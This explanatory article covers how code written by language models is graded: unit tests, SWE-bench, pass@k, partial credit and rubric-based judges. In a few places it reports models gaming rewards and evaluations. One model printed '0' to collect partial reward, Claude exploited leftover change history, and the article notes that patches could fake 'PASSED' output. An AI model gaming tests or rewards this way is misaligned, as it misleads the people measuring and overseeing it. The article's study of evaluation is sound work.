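# Grading code written by language models: correct, passable, wrong, and what unit tests can tell

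## What is being graded when a model writes code?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer code as well as prose. To measure how well a model writes code, evaluators use a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of programming tasks with an agreed method of grading the answers. The model attempts every task, and its score is the share of attempts that receive a favourable verdict. Many benchmarks have only two verdicts, solved and not solved. Other evaluators sort answers into three levels, usually some version of correct, passable and wrong, but they define the middle level in quite different ways.

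Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024), in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, reviewed 14 benchmarks and found that a task can have up to four components: a description of what the code should do, surrounding code for the answer to fit into, a set of tests, and a reference solution written by a human. What the grade measures depends heavily on how much surrounding code there is.

### Writing one function

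The simpler kind of task is to write a single function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. The best-known example is HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in the programming language Python. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because their models had trained on much of the code that programmers share online, which already contained solutions to many published puzzles. The model receives the function's name, its inputs and a docstring, which is a description in ordinary language at the top of the function, often with an example or two. The model has to write the rest of the function.

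In the first problem, the function `has_close_elements` receives a list of numbers and a threshold, and must return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running evaluations, reproduces the test for this problem. With a shorter list of numbers, its first two checks look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([1.0, 3.9, 4.0], 0.3) == True
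    assert candidate([1.0, 3.9, 4.0], 0.05) == False
```

This is a unit test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. `candidate` is the function the model wrote, and `assert` stops the program with an error if the comparison after it is false. In the first check, the function should return True because 3.9 and 4.0 are only 0.1 apart. The second check uses the same list with a threshold of 0.05, so the function should return False. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a problem counts as solved only if the model's code passes all of its tests.

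These checks are called hidden tests because they are left out of the model's prompt. If the prompt included them, the model could write code that returned the expected answers for the listed inputs and did nothing else. Anyone can download the HumanEval tests, though, and *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists this as a limitation of the benchmark because the tests may end up in a later model's training data.

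Evaluators now run the code a model writes, but they used to measure how closely its text matched a reference solution, often with BLEU, a machine-translation score based on overlapping word sequences. However, programs that share almost no text can behave identically, and changing a single character can alter what a program does. When Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores with functional behaviour, they found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

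Reference solutions are still useful for checking the task itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing one for every task, because an answer that passes all the graders proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work as intended.

### Changing an existing project

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large bodies of code that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from such changes, taken from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue. A contributor responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Maintainers had merged each of these,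 and each resolved an issue and included changes to the project's tests.

The model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole project as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It must return a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code. Jimenez and colleagues took the grading material from the contributor's pull request. The changes to ordinary code became the reference solution, or "gold patch", and the changes to test files supplied the hidden tests.

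They then ran the tests once without the gold patch and once with it. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail without the patch and pass with it, check that the reported problem is gone. Every task has at least one. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, check that the patch has not broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 of these. A model's patch resolves the issue only if every test in both sets passes.

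OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a clear example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that expression and checks that it returns the right formula.

A good test also catches a fix that works only for the case in the bug report. One SWE-bench issue described a fault in the documentation generator Sphinx that appeared when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for the benchmark, edited the correct function but wrote it as though the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off exposed the mistake.

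### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A false pass is wrong code that the tests accept. Suppose a model's `has_close_elements` compares each number only with its neighbour in the list. It would pass both of the checks described above. But with a threshold of 0.3, it would return False for the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1, although the first and last numbers are 0.1 apart.

A false fail is correct code that fails the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a task from the project pylint whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks whose tests depend on names that the fix introduces, but they missed this one.

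Part of the explanation is where the tests come from. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, contributors write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change. They have their own function names and wording in mind, and no reason to allow for a different solution. They also have little reason to test every input on which someone else's attempt might fail.

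### Tests, people and LLM judges

Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds: code-based, human and model-based. Unit tests are code-based, and so is static analysis, in which a program checks code for problems such as type errors or security flaws without running it. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible. But a unit test checks only the code's results on chosen inputs and, if the evaluator adds a timer, how long the code takes to run. False comments and meaningless variable names don't affect the verdict.

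A person reading the code may notice that a function ignores a case nobody tested, or that it duplicates something elsewhere in the project. Anthropic treats expert judgment as the standard for calibrating LLM judges, but expert review is expensive and slow. Experts also make mistakes. When OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to vet SWE-bench tasks, it had three of them label each task separately, because a single reader easily misses a problem. A reviewer who reads the code without running it also has to work out its behaviour in their head.

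An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answer, usually by a rubric, which is a written list of levels or criteria. It can read what a human reviewer can (the code, the comments, and as much of the surrounding project as the evaluator supplies) for thousands of answers. Its verdict may change from one run to the next, though, and Anthropic advises checking it against human experts. Unless the evaluator lets it run the code, an LLM judge can only grade by reading, like a human reviewer who doesn't run the code.

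In practice, evaluators combine them. According to Anthropic, coding evaluations typically use unit tests for correctness and an LLM judge with a rubric for overall quality. In its example, the model has to fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. Unit tests check that the system now refuses empty passwords, an LLM judge applies a code-quality rubric, and static analysis tools scan the code.

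### Four properties in one grade

Using several graders makes sense because "good code" covers several properties that need not go together. Four come up often: correct behaviour, speed, documentation, and readability or fit with the project.

Code behaves correctly if it does what the task requires on every input it is supposed to handle. Tests check this only for the inputs they include. Paul and colleagues therefore define a program as correct *with respect to* a given set of tests, but headline percentages often omit that qualification.

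Correct programs can differ greatly in speed. `has_close_elements` can compare every number with every other, or sort the list first and compare only neighbours. Both methods are correct, but on a list of a million numbers the first takes about 500 billion comparisons and the second roughly 20 million. Chen and colleagues reported slow answers separately when they tested their 2021 model Codex on APPS, a collection of problems from coding-challenge sites. Given 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.70% of the interview-level problems within the time limit. Counting programs that failed no test but ran out of time on some of them more than doubled the figure, to 7.94%.

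Some current tasks grade correctness and speed separately. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes one from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The hidden grader has one gate for correctness, which compares the new code's output with that of NetworkX, and another for speed, which requires the code to run at least 5,000 times faster.

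Unit tests are close to useless for grading documentation, because a function can run correctly even if its docstring is bad. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to write docstrings for existing code, they had no automatic way to grade them, so they checked 1,640 by hand. They accepted a docstring only if it specified the code accurately and uniquely. Common failures included leaving out an important detail, such as a requirement to round to two decimal places.

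Readability and fit with the project matter to the people who will have to maintain the code. Jimenez and colleagues examined a small sample of patches by 2023 models and found that they tended to solve the stated problem and nothing more. The models wrote primitive Python, made little use of the functions and libraries already available, and paid little attention to the project's style. Partly for this reason, the paper warns that tests alone are insufficient. Models have improved enormously since then, but they still write code that passes tests without fitting the project. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had open-source maintainers write criteria for whether a patch to their own project is mergeable, meaning good enough to add without changes. The criteria cover behaviour and also things like following the project's conventions and reusing its existing code. In October 2026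 the best model Cognition tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

A single grade can mix these properties without anyone noticing. For example, a patch that fixes the bug but runs slowly and has no comments is correct by the tests, but a maintainer might call it passable or send it back. Neither grade is mistaken, because they measure different properties.

### Where the scores go

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that AI companies put coding scores in their launch announcements, and that the same scores appear in sales presentations and plans for adopting the tools. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

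OpenAI says evaluation results also "inform OpenAI's deployment and safety decisions", including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its models. In 2024, it used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model could act autonomously to a worrying degree.

False passes are the bigger problem for a company buying a coding tool, because they make the tool look better than it is, but someone checking whether a model has become dangerously capable has more reason to worry about false fails, which make it look weaker. OpenAI had this second concern in 2024, when it concluded that SWE-bench systematically underestimated models and released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on that subset and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation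 in July after finding faults in SWE-Bench Pro's tasks and tests too.

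## What can "correct", "passable" and "wrong" mean?

On HumanEval and SWE-bench, an answer is either solved or unsolved, with no level in between. Evaluators who want to add "passable" have to define it themselves, because there is no standard definition. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found that benchmarks and evaluation practices were "not yet standardized". Eighteen of the studies measured whether the code worked, 12 looked at how easy it would be to maintain, and only four measured efficiency.

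Existing scales give the middle category at least three meanings:

- The code passes some of the tests but not all of them.
- The code passes all of the tests, but it is slow, undocumented or hard to read.
- The code fails, but a programmer could repair it quickly.

### One task, four answers

An invented example shows how far these meanings can differ. A model has to write a function, `first_repeat`, that reads a list of numbers from left to right and returns the first value to appear a second time, or None if nothing repeats. For the list 4, 7, 7, 4 the right result is 7, because the second 7 comes before the second 4. Of the ten hidden tests, seven use lists with a repeated value and three use lists without one, including an empty list.

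Answer A is right, fast and documented:

```python
def first_repeat(values):
    """Return the first value to appear a second time, or None."""
    seen = set()
    for value in values:
        if value in seen:
            return value
        seen.add(value)
    return None
```

It keeps a record, `seen`, of the values it has met so far, so it only has to go through the list once.

Answer B compares each value with every value before it. It always returns the right result, but it has no documentation and is as slow on long lists as the version of `has_close_elements` that compares every pair.

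Answer C works like A, except that it starts by putting the list's first value into `seen` and then goes through the rest. An empty list has no first value, so C crashes on that test and passes the other nine. Adding a line at the top that returns None if the list is empty would fix it.

Answer D returns None whatever the list contains. That is the right result for the three lists without repeats, so D passes three tests.

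| Answer | Tests passed | "Passable" = passes some tests | "Passable" = works but is slow or undocumented | "Passable" = fails but is quick to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/10 | correct | correct | correct |
| B | 10/10 | correct | passable | correct |
| C | 9/10 | passable | wrong | passable |
| D | 3/10 | passable | wrong | wrong |

Only A gets the same label in every column. Depending on the column, an evaluator could truthfully report that none, a quarter or half of these answers are wrong.

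The three definitions also need different evidence. A program can count passed tests without human help. Someone has to time the code and look for documentation to separate A from B, and work out what a repair would involve to separate C from D.

### Passing some of the tests

In *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023) gave the HumanEval problems to three tools and sorted the answers by the share of tests passed. They called an answer partially correct if it passed at least one test but not all. They also had results for an earlier version of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

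| Tool | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, earlier version | 28.7% | 51.2% | 20.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, newer version | 46.3% | 23.2% | 30.5% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer, January 2023 | 31.1% | 40.2% | 28.7% |
| ChatGPT, January 2023 | 65.2% | 22.6% | 12.2% |

These tools are long out of date, but the figures show how much a comparison can depend on how the middle category is counted. The newer Copilot got more problems completely right than the earlier one, and also more completely wrong. Its success rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% if only correct answers count, but fell from 79.9% to 69.5% if partially correct answers count too.

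Yetiştiren and colleagues argue that partially correct answers deserve some credit, because programmers rarely get code right on the first attempt and a passed test may indicate that the code could be corrected with more work. This argument depends on how easily the code can be repaired, and the number of tests passed is weak evidence of that. Answer D passes three tests, but a programmer would still have to write the whole function. The newer Copilot's 38 partially correct answers also varied. Ten passed more than three quarters of their tests, and six passed a quarter or fewer.

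They also classed an answer as invalid, with a correctness score of zero, if it raised an error when they ran it. One such answer from Copilot was supposed to return the larger of two numbers, either of which might be written as text. It works on two ordinary numbers but crashes if one is an ordinary number and the other is text. By this rule, answer C is incorrect because it crashes on the empty list, and answer D is partially correct because it never crashes, although a programmer choosing between them would prefer C.

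Jimenez and colleagues sorted SWE-bench patches into six outcomes based on which tests failed, rather than how many. Three of the outcomes are kinds of partial success. A "Breaking Resolved" patch fixes the reported problem but breaks something that used to work. A "Partially Resolved" patch breaks nothing but leaves part of the problem in place, and a "Work in Progress" patch has both faults. A maintainer would find these labels more useful than a percentage because they describe what still needs doing. But none of the three counts towards a model's score. They were also fairly uncommon among the 2023 models' patches, since most of the unresolved ones didn't fix a single fail-to-pass test.

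### Passing all of the tests

Researchers in program repair, the field that builds software for fixing bugs automatically, usually call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the given tests. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) uses this definition, and defines a "correct" patch as one that people have analysed and judged to be correct. A plausible patch that turns out to be incorrect is a false pass, like the version of `has_close_elements` that compares only neighbouring numbers.

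According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers used to report how many of a system's patches passed all the tests, and seldom asked whether the patches did what the developers intended. The field adopted this distinction after Qi and colleagues examined the plausible patches from three repair systems and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect.

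*On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) adds two lower levels. A "nonsensical" patch stops the program from compiling, so it can't run. An "in-plausible" patch compiles but fails some tests. On this scale, C and D are in-plausible, and A and B are plausible until someone has examined them.

"Plausible" comes between failure and "correct", but it records how much checking someone has done, not that the code is mediocre. A reviewer who reads A and B will move both up to "correct", even though B is still slow. The paper doesn't call the remaining patches incorrect, because its procedure for confirming correctness misses some patches that are equivalent to the developers' own.

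*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) applies the term to patches that language models wrote for SWE-bench. It looks for inputs on which a plausible patch and the reference solution behave differently. A patch that differs is incorrect only if its behaviour violates what the program is expected to do. If the issue doesn't fully specify the behaviour, both versions may be acceptable.

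Evaluators who use "passable" for code that works but has other faults need more than a test result. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to grade such code, used in the first version of Cognition's benchmark. The maintainer who writes a task divides the grading criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and non-blockers, such as code style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. A patch that meets them all passes, and its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so working code with poor style scores between zero and full marks.

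Blockers can include speed, so answer B's grade would depend on the maintainer. B would get zero, like C and D, if the maintainer treated speed as a blocker, and would pass with a lower score than A if speed were a non-blocker.

One FrontierCode task shows how severe this can be. The model had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that sends warnings to the program's error output, and use it for every warning in the project. For warnings that run to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used `LOG_WARNING` for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place. Using the function for the whole message was a blocker, so a patch that uses it only for the first line fails. Another maintainer might reasonably have made it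 a non-blocker and called the patch passable.

### Judging by the work left to do

*ICE-Score* (2023), a method for grading code with language models, includes a usefulness scale that comes close to measuring repair effort. Code that solves the problem gets 4. Code that "needs to be slightly changed" gets 3, and code that needs significant changes but is still useful gets 2. Code gets 1 if it contains something relevant but "it is easier to write the solution from scratch". Irrelevant code gets 0.

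A and B would both get 4 on this scale, because it doesn't cover speed or documentation. C would get 3 and D at most 1. *ICE-Score* has a second scale for correctness, so that how much the code fails is graded separately from how much repair it needs. The correctness scale runs from 0 for code that fails all possible tests to 4 for code that passes them all. D would get more than 0 for correctness, because it gives the right answer for every list without repeats.

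*StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) instead grades answers by whether the user still needs help. Its 925 questions come from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Some are about concepts, with no code to run. An LLM judge compares the model's answer to each question with the one the site's users accepted, and scores it from 0 to 3.

| Score | Level | From the wording of the rubric |
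|---|---|---|
| 3 | Optimal | "highly accurate and detailed" |
| 2 | Acceptable | "enabling the user to proceed without additional help" |
| 1 | Partially unacceptable | "some correct information but significant inaccuracies or lacks important details" |
| 0 | Fully unacceptable | "incorrect, irrelevant, or contains significant errors and misinformation" |

Scores of 2 and 3 count as acceptable, and the benchmark's main result is the percentage of answers with these scores. The four levels split the middle category in two, so an answer that is just good enough counts as a success and one that is only partly right counts as a failure.

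B would probably get 2, since its user can carry on without more help, at least if their lists are short. C is harder to place, because someone whose lists are never empty could use it as it stands, while someone else would have to find out why their program crashed. The same code could deserve a 2 from one user and a 1 from another, which is a problem for any scale that depends on what the user does next.

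### One grade or several

*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels. The benchmark pairs each real question that a programmer asked about a GitHub project with a list of conditions that a satisfactory answer must meet. The model discusses the problem with a simulated user, and an LLM judge then grades its help. "Correct" help is fully accurate and meets all the user's conditions. "Partially correct" covers "minor technical flaws or partial condition satisfaction", and "incorrect" covers "major errors, unmet conditions", or a failure when the benchmark builds and tests the project.

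The two lower definitions overlap, because an answer that meets three of four conditions has partially satisfied them and also has an unmet condition. The middle level also mixes two meanings, because a minor flaw might be quick to fix, whereas meeting the other half of the user's conditions might take days. Kim and colleagues do keep length out of the verdict by having the judge record separately whether the answer is too terse, too verbose or about right.

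The unclear boundary matters because so many answers fall near it. Kim and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, and all six gave more partially correct answers than correct ones. ChatGPT 4.1 Mini did best on questions from recently created projects, with 16.5% correct, 30.4% partially correct and 53.1% incorrect. The model helped with about a sixth of the questions if only correct answers count, or nearly half if partially correct answers count too.

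University teachers have long had to grade code that runs but isn't good, and some give two grades. The University of Chicago's *Rubric for Programming Assignments* has one score for completeness and another for code quality, each on a scale of Exemplary, Satisfactory, Needs Improvement and Ungradable. Automated tests alone determine the completeness score. The quality score covers design, style and, confusingly, "correctness", which here refers to problems that the tests don't explicitly capture but that could make the code behave incorrectly or inefficiently.

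B would get full marks for completeness but lose marks for quality, because it is slow and has no docstring. C would lose marks for completeness, but its quality could still be Exemplary. That level allows a few small mistakes if they need only minor changes and don't suggest that the student has misunderstood the material. The Satisfactory level is for code that is correct overall but shows a fundamental misunderstanding in a few places. Whether a mistake reflects a misunderstanding matters a great deal in a course, but much less to someone who just wants working code from a model.

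Under the rubric, code that won't run at all gets Needs Improvement for quality if a few simple fixes would get it running, and Ungradable otherwise. Students can run the tests before they submit, so code that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers is also Ungradable for quality, however many tests it passes.

Two benchmarks from 2026 also give separate grades. In *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model sets up a project, fixes an issue and writes tests for the fix. An LLM judge gives each stage two scores from 0 to 2, one from reading the model's work and one from running it. If the setup fails completely, the later stages can't be run and get zero for running, but they keep their scores for reading, so a good fix still earns some credit.

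*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, November 2026) goes furthest. It rebuilds 129 tasks from requests that people had made to coding agents, and grades each result 0, 1 or 2 on eleven dimensions. These cover all three meanings of "passable" under different headings. Whether the code does what the user asked counts for 22.5% of the total, whether it runs for 20%, readability for 7.5%, use of time and memory for 5%, and the effort needed to repair any remaining defects for another 5%. A judge must also avoid penalising one defect under several headings, which would be easy to do with C's crash.

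The weights come from experts' judgments of how much each dimension matters to users. When people explained why they preferred one piece of code to another, 58.5% of the explanations mentioned whether it did what they had asked for. Only 6.2% mentioned speed or memory, and 4.6% mentioned the effort or risk of repair. Under these weights, if all eleven dimensions applied, B could lose at most 12.5 points out of 100 for being slow and hard to read, so its score would be much closer to A's than a reader might expect from the label "passable".

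Even with eleven grades, someone has to decide what a 1 means. When Shi and colleagues check whether their LLM judge agrees with people about usability, they count any grade above 0 as at least partially usable, but in *StackEval* a 1 is a failure.

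## How do unit tests turn code into a score, and can they give partial credit?

A grading program has to carry out several steps before a benchmark such as HumanEval or SWE-bench can record an answer as solved or unsolved, and a mistake at any step can change the result.

### From an answer to a verdict

The grading program first has to separate the code from everything else the model wrote. When Chen and colleagues ran Codex on HumanEval, the model tended to keep writing after finishing the function, so they cut it off as soon as it began a new unindented line with a word such as `def`, `class` or `print`. Today's chat models usually surround their code with explanation, which the program has to discard. On SWE-bench the answer is a patch, and a patch that can't be applied to the project's files fails before any tests run.

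Next, the program runs the code in isolation, because nobody has checked the code and it could delete files or contact other computers. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, a closed environment that kept the model's programs from reaching the rest of the machine or the network. SWE-bench uses Docker containers, which package a project with the software it needs, so that a patch gets the same result on different computers. Isolation also stops one attempt from helping the next. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the change history left by earlier attempts.

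The tests usually run with a time limit, because a program stuck in a loop would never finish. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds on APPS. Test results can also be misleading. SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation of its grading program, explains that a patch can print "PASSED" itself, so the program also checks whether the test command ended with an error. A patch might also cause the test runner to skip the fail-to-pass tests, so the program counts a skipped one as failed. If there are no readable results and the log shows that the machine ran out of memory, the program flags a probable fault in the environment but still counts the task as unresolved.

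Finally, the program applies the all-pass rule, which is equivalent to multiplying the test results for each task. Each test counts as 1 if the code passes it and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the product 0. The benchmark's score is the average of these products over all the tasks. A model that solves 123 of HumanEval's 164 problems scores 75%, whether its other 41 answers were nearly right or nonsense.

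### Several attempts at each task

A language model usually writes a different answer each time, so a score based on one attempt per task depends partly on luck. Evaluators often ask for several answers and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes all the tests. Paul and colleagues trace the idea to a 2019 study by Kulal and colleagues, who had a model write 100 programs per task and counted the task as solved if any passed.

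The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to generate five answers per task and see whether one passes. But this gives only a yes or no for each task, and another five answers might give the opposite result. Chen and colleagues found a steadier method, which is to generate more answers than k and calculate what would happen on average if someone picked k of them at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

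Here n is the number of answers generated for the task, c is the number that pass every test, and k is the number of answers picked. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers from n, ignoring order. Since n−c answers fail, C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that all k picked answers fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one passes. The evaluator does this for each task and averages the results. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.

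Suppose a model writes ten answers to a task and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1, seven of the ten possible picks are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of answers that pass. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

Calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 0.30 instead gives 0.83, which is too low. This shortcut treats each pick as if the previous answer had gone back into the pile, so the same failure could come up twice. Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut is biased, and evaluators still use their formula. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it, as does *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for training several coding models together.

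In this example, pass@5 is 0.92 even though seven of the ten answers are wrong and any one answer has only a 30% chance of being right. The score doesn't show which three answers pass, whether those three are fast and readable, or how badly the other seven fail. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to having an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k answers. Their model Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one answer per problem and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100. When they instead chose the answer with the highest average probability under the model, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%.

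High values of k make sense if the user has good tests of their own and can throw away the failures. Paul and colleagues object that people don't normally run a model several times on the same request. For products that have to work every time, Anthropic suggests pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

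Two reported pass@1 scores may differ because of the evaluators' settings as well as the models, as Lambert notes in his course slides on training language models. One such setting is temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers are more likely to include at least one success.

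### Counting the share of tests passed

The simplest way to give partial credit is to record the share of tests each answer passes. The average test pass rate is the mean of these shares across tasks, so every task counts equally, however many tests it has. If a model's answers pass one of two tests on one task and five of 50 on another, the average is 30%, even though they passed only six of the 52 tests.

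Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, reported this average alongside the all-pass score, which they called strict accuracy. Their test set has 5,000 problems with an average of 21.2 tests each. These are some of the results, all for models that are now of historical interest only:

| Model | Average test pass rate, all problems | All-pass score, all problems | Average test pass rate, interview level | All-pass score, interview level |
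|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 7.96% | 0.68% | 9.11% | 0.70% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | 10.15% | 1.12% | 9.85% | 0.57% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.55% | 0.06% | 0.65% | 0.03% |

The average test pass rate is around ten times the all-pass score, so anyone comparing two published figures has to know which measure each one uses. The two measures can also rank models differently. On the interview-level problems, GPT-Neo passed a larger share of tests than GPT-2 but solved fewer problems, though the difference in problems solved was very small: out of 3,000, GPT-Neo solved about 17 and GPT-2 about 21.

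Hendrycks and colleagues reported both scores because they worried that the all-pass rule would hide progress while models were solving almost no problems. On the competition-level problems, for example, GPT-Neo passed 6.54% of the tests without solving any. They expected that researchers might drop the average once models became more capable. That same year, Chen and colleagues reported only strict accuracy when they ran Codex on APPS.

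The average share of tests passed is still used as a score. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) used it as the main measure for Python classes (bundles of related functions and data) written by seven models, including GPT-5. The paper reports "84–89% correctness" on classes that researchers had invented for an earlier benchmark, and 25–34% on classes from real projects. That gap is large enough to matter under any measure, but the percentages are shares of tests passed, not shares of classes that were fully correct. A model that passed nine tests out of ten on every class would score 90% without getting one class entirely right.

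### Why passing most of the tests may not mean nearly correct

The share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close code is to correct, for several reasons. It therefore doesn't work well for defining a middle category, such as calling code passable if it passes between 50% and 99% of its tests.

Several tests can check the same behavior, so one bug can lower the score a little or a lot. Suppose a function is wrong only for negative numbers. If one of its ten tests includes a negative number, it scores 90%, and if six do, it scores 40%, even though the bug and the repair are the same.

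Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, measured this overlap on programming contest problems. For each problem, they made a table with a row for each wrong program, a column for each test, and a 1 wherever the program failed the test. They calculated the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows where none can be produced by combining the others. That many well-chosen tests are always enough to tell every pattern of failures apart, and the remaining tests don't separate the wrong programs any further. The rank averages about 11 across the 877 problems in their final benchmark.

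Easy tests also give credit to programs that ignore their input. Answer D above, which returns None for every list, passed three tests out of ten. Some APPS problems have only YES and NO as possible outputs, so a program that always prints NO passes every test where NO is correct.

Models can learn to exploit partial credit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn a high reward more likely. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program earned the full reward of 1 for passing all its tests, and 0.2 if it finished without an error but produced a wrong output. The model soon concentrated on earning the 0.2, often by announcing a "draft" and writing a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0".

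But nearly finished code can score zero. If the tests import the function under a name that the model didn't use, as in the pylint example, the import fails before any test can run, and a correct function gets 0 out of 10. A syntax error, such as a missing colon, has the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues found syntax errors in about 59% of GPT-3's answers to introductory problems, and some of that code would have worked with the right formatting.

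Li and colleagues tested whether the share of tests passed can guide a model towards correct code. They trained three small models with each of two rewards. One was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and the other was the share of tests passed. They trained one of the models with two algorithms, which made four comparisons. The share reward gave much more varied feedback but didn't produce better models. Its pass@1 ranged from 0.3 percentage points higher to 2.2 points lower than with the all-or-nothing reward, and its pass@16 was about two points lower in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

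Li and colleagues' explanation is that programs can pass many tests through shortcuts or brute force, while a program that needs one small fix may fail most of them. Training a small model differs from grading a finished answer, and the differences between the rewards were modest. But if passing more tests reliably meant a program was closer to correct, the extra feedback should have helped.

### Other routes to partial credit

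Evaluators can do better than a raw count by looking at which tests failed, as Jimenez and colleagues did with labels such as "Partially Resolved". Anthropic similarly recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. In its example, a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is clearly better than one that fails at the first step. The same approach suits a coding task with separate features, as long as someone defines the features in advance and writes tests for each.

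Another option is to give credit for how far the program gets. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a staged reward for training. A program gets 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This separates failures that would all score zero on the tests, which may help early in training. The reward would make a poor grade for a user, because a program that prints one wrong word gets 0.6, and a program that passes three tests out of ten gets 0.72.

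Similarity to a reference solution also gives a score between 0 and 1. *CodeForge-MA* tracks it during training, when pass@1 is hard to interpret, but never uses it to choose between models. Researchers have combined similarity and test results into a hybrid score.

### Repairing the code before grading it

All of these methods leave out the thing a programmer would most like to know about failing code, which is how much work it needs. Memon and Mohamed (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, tried to measure this for introductory programming courses. They propose running unit tests first and giving code that passes its grade automatically. Code that fails goes to a language model, which can grade it in one of two ways:

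- In Direct grading, the model reads the code and applies a rubric covering syntax, logic, output and style.
- In Reverse grading, the model first repairs the code, lists its fixes and classifies each as minor or major. It then deducts marks according to the repairs.

Memon and Mohamed compared the two methods using GPT-4, a model from 2023. They couldn't obtain real students' work in time, so they had another model, Gemini Flash 2.0, write Java answers of good, moderate and poor quality. One moderate answer, for a task about prime numbers, was missing a semicolon. Human tutors graded the same answers. GPT-4 used both a 10-point rubric and a more detailed 100-point version, and Memon and Mohamed converted the 100-point scores back to a scale of 10. These are the average scores:

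| Grader | Poor code | Moderate code | Good code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct, 10-point | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| Direct, 100-point | 3.94 | 6.21 | 7.81 |
| Reverse, 10-point | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |
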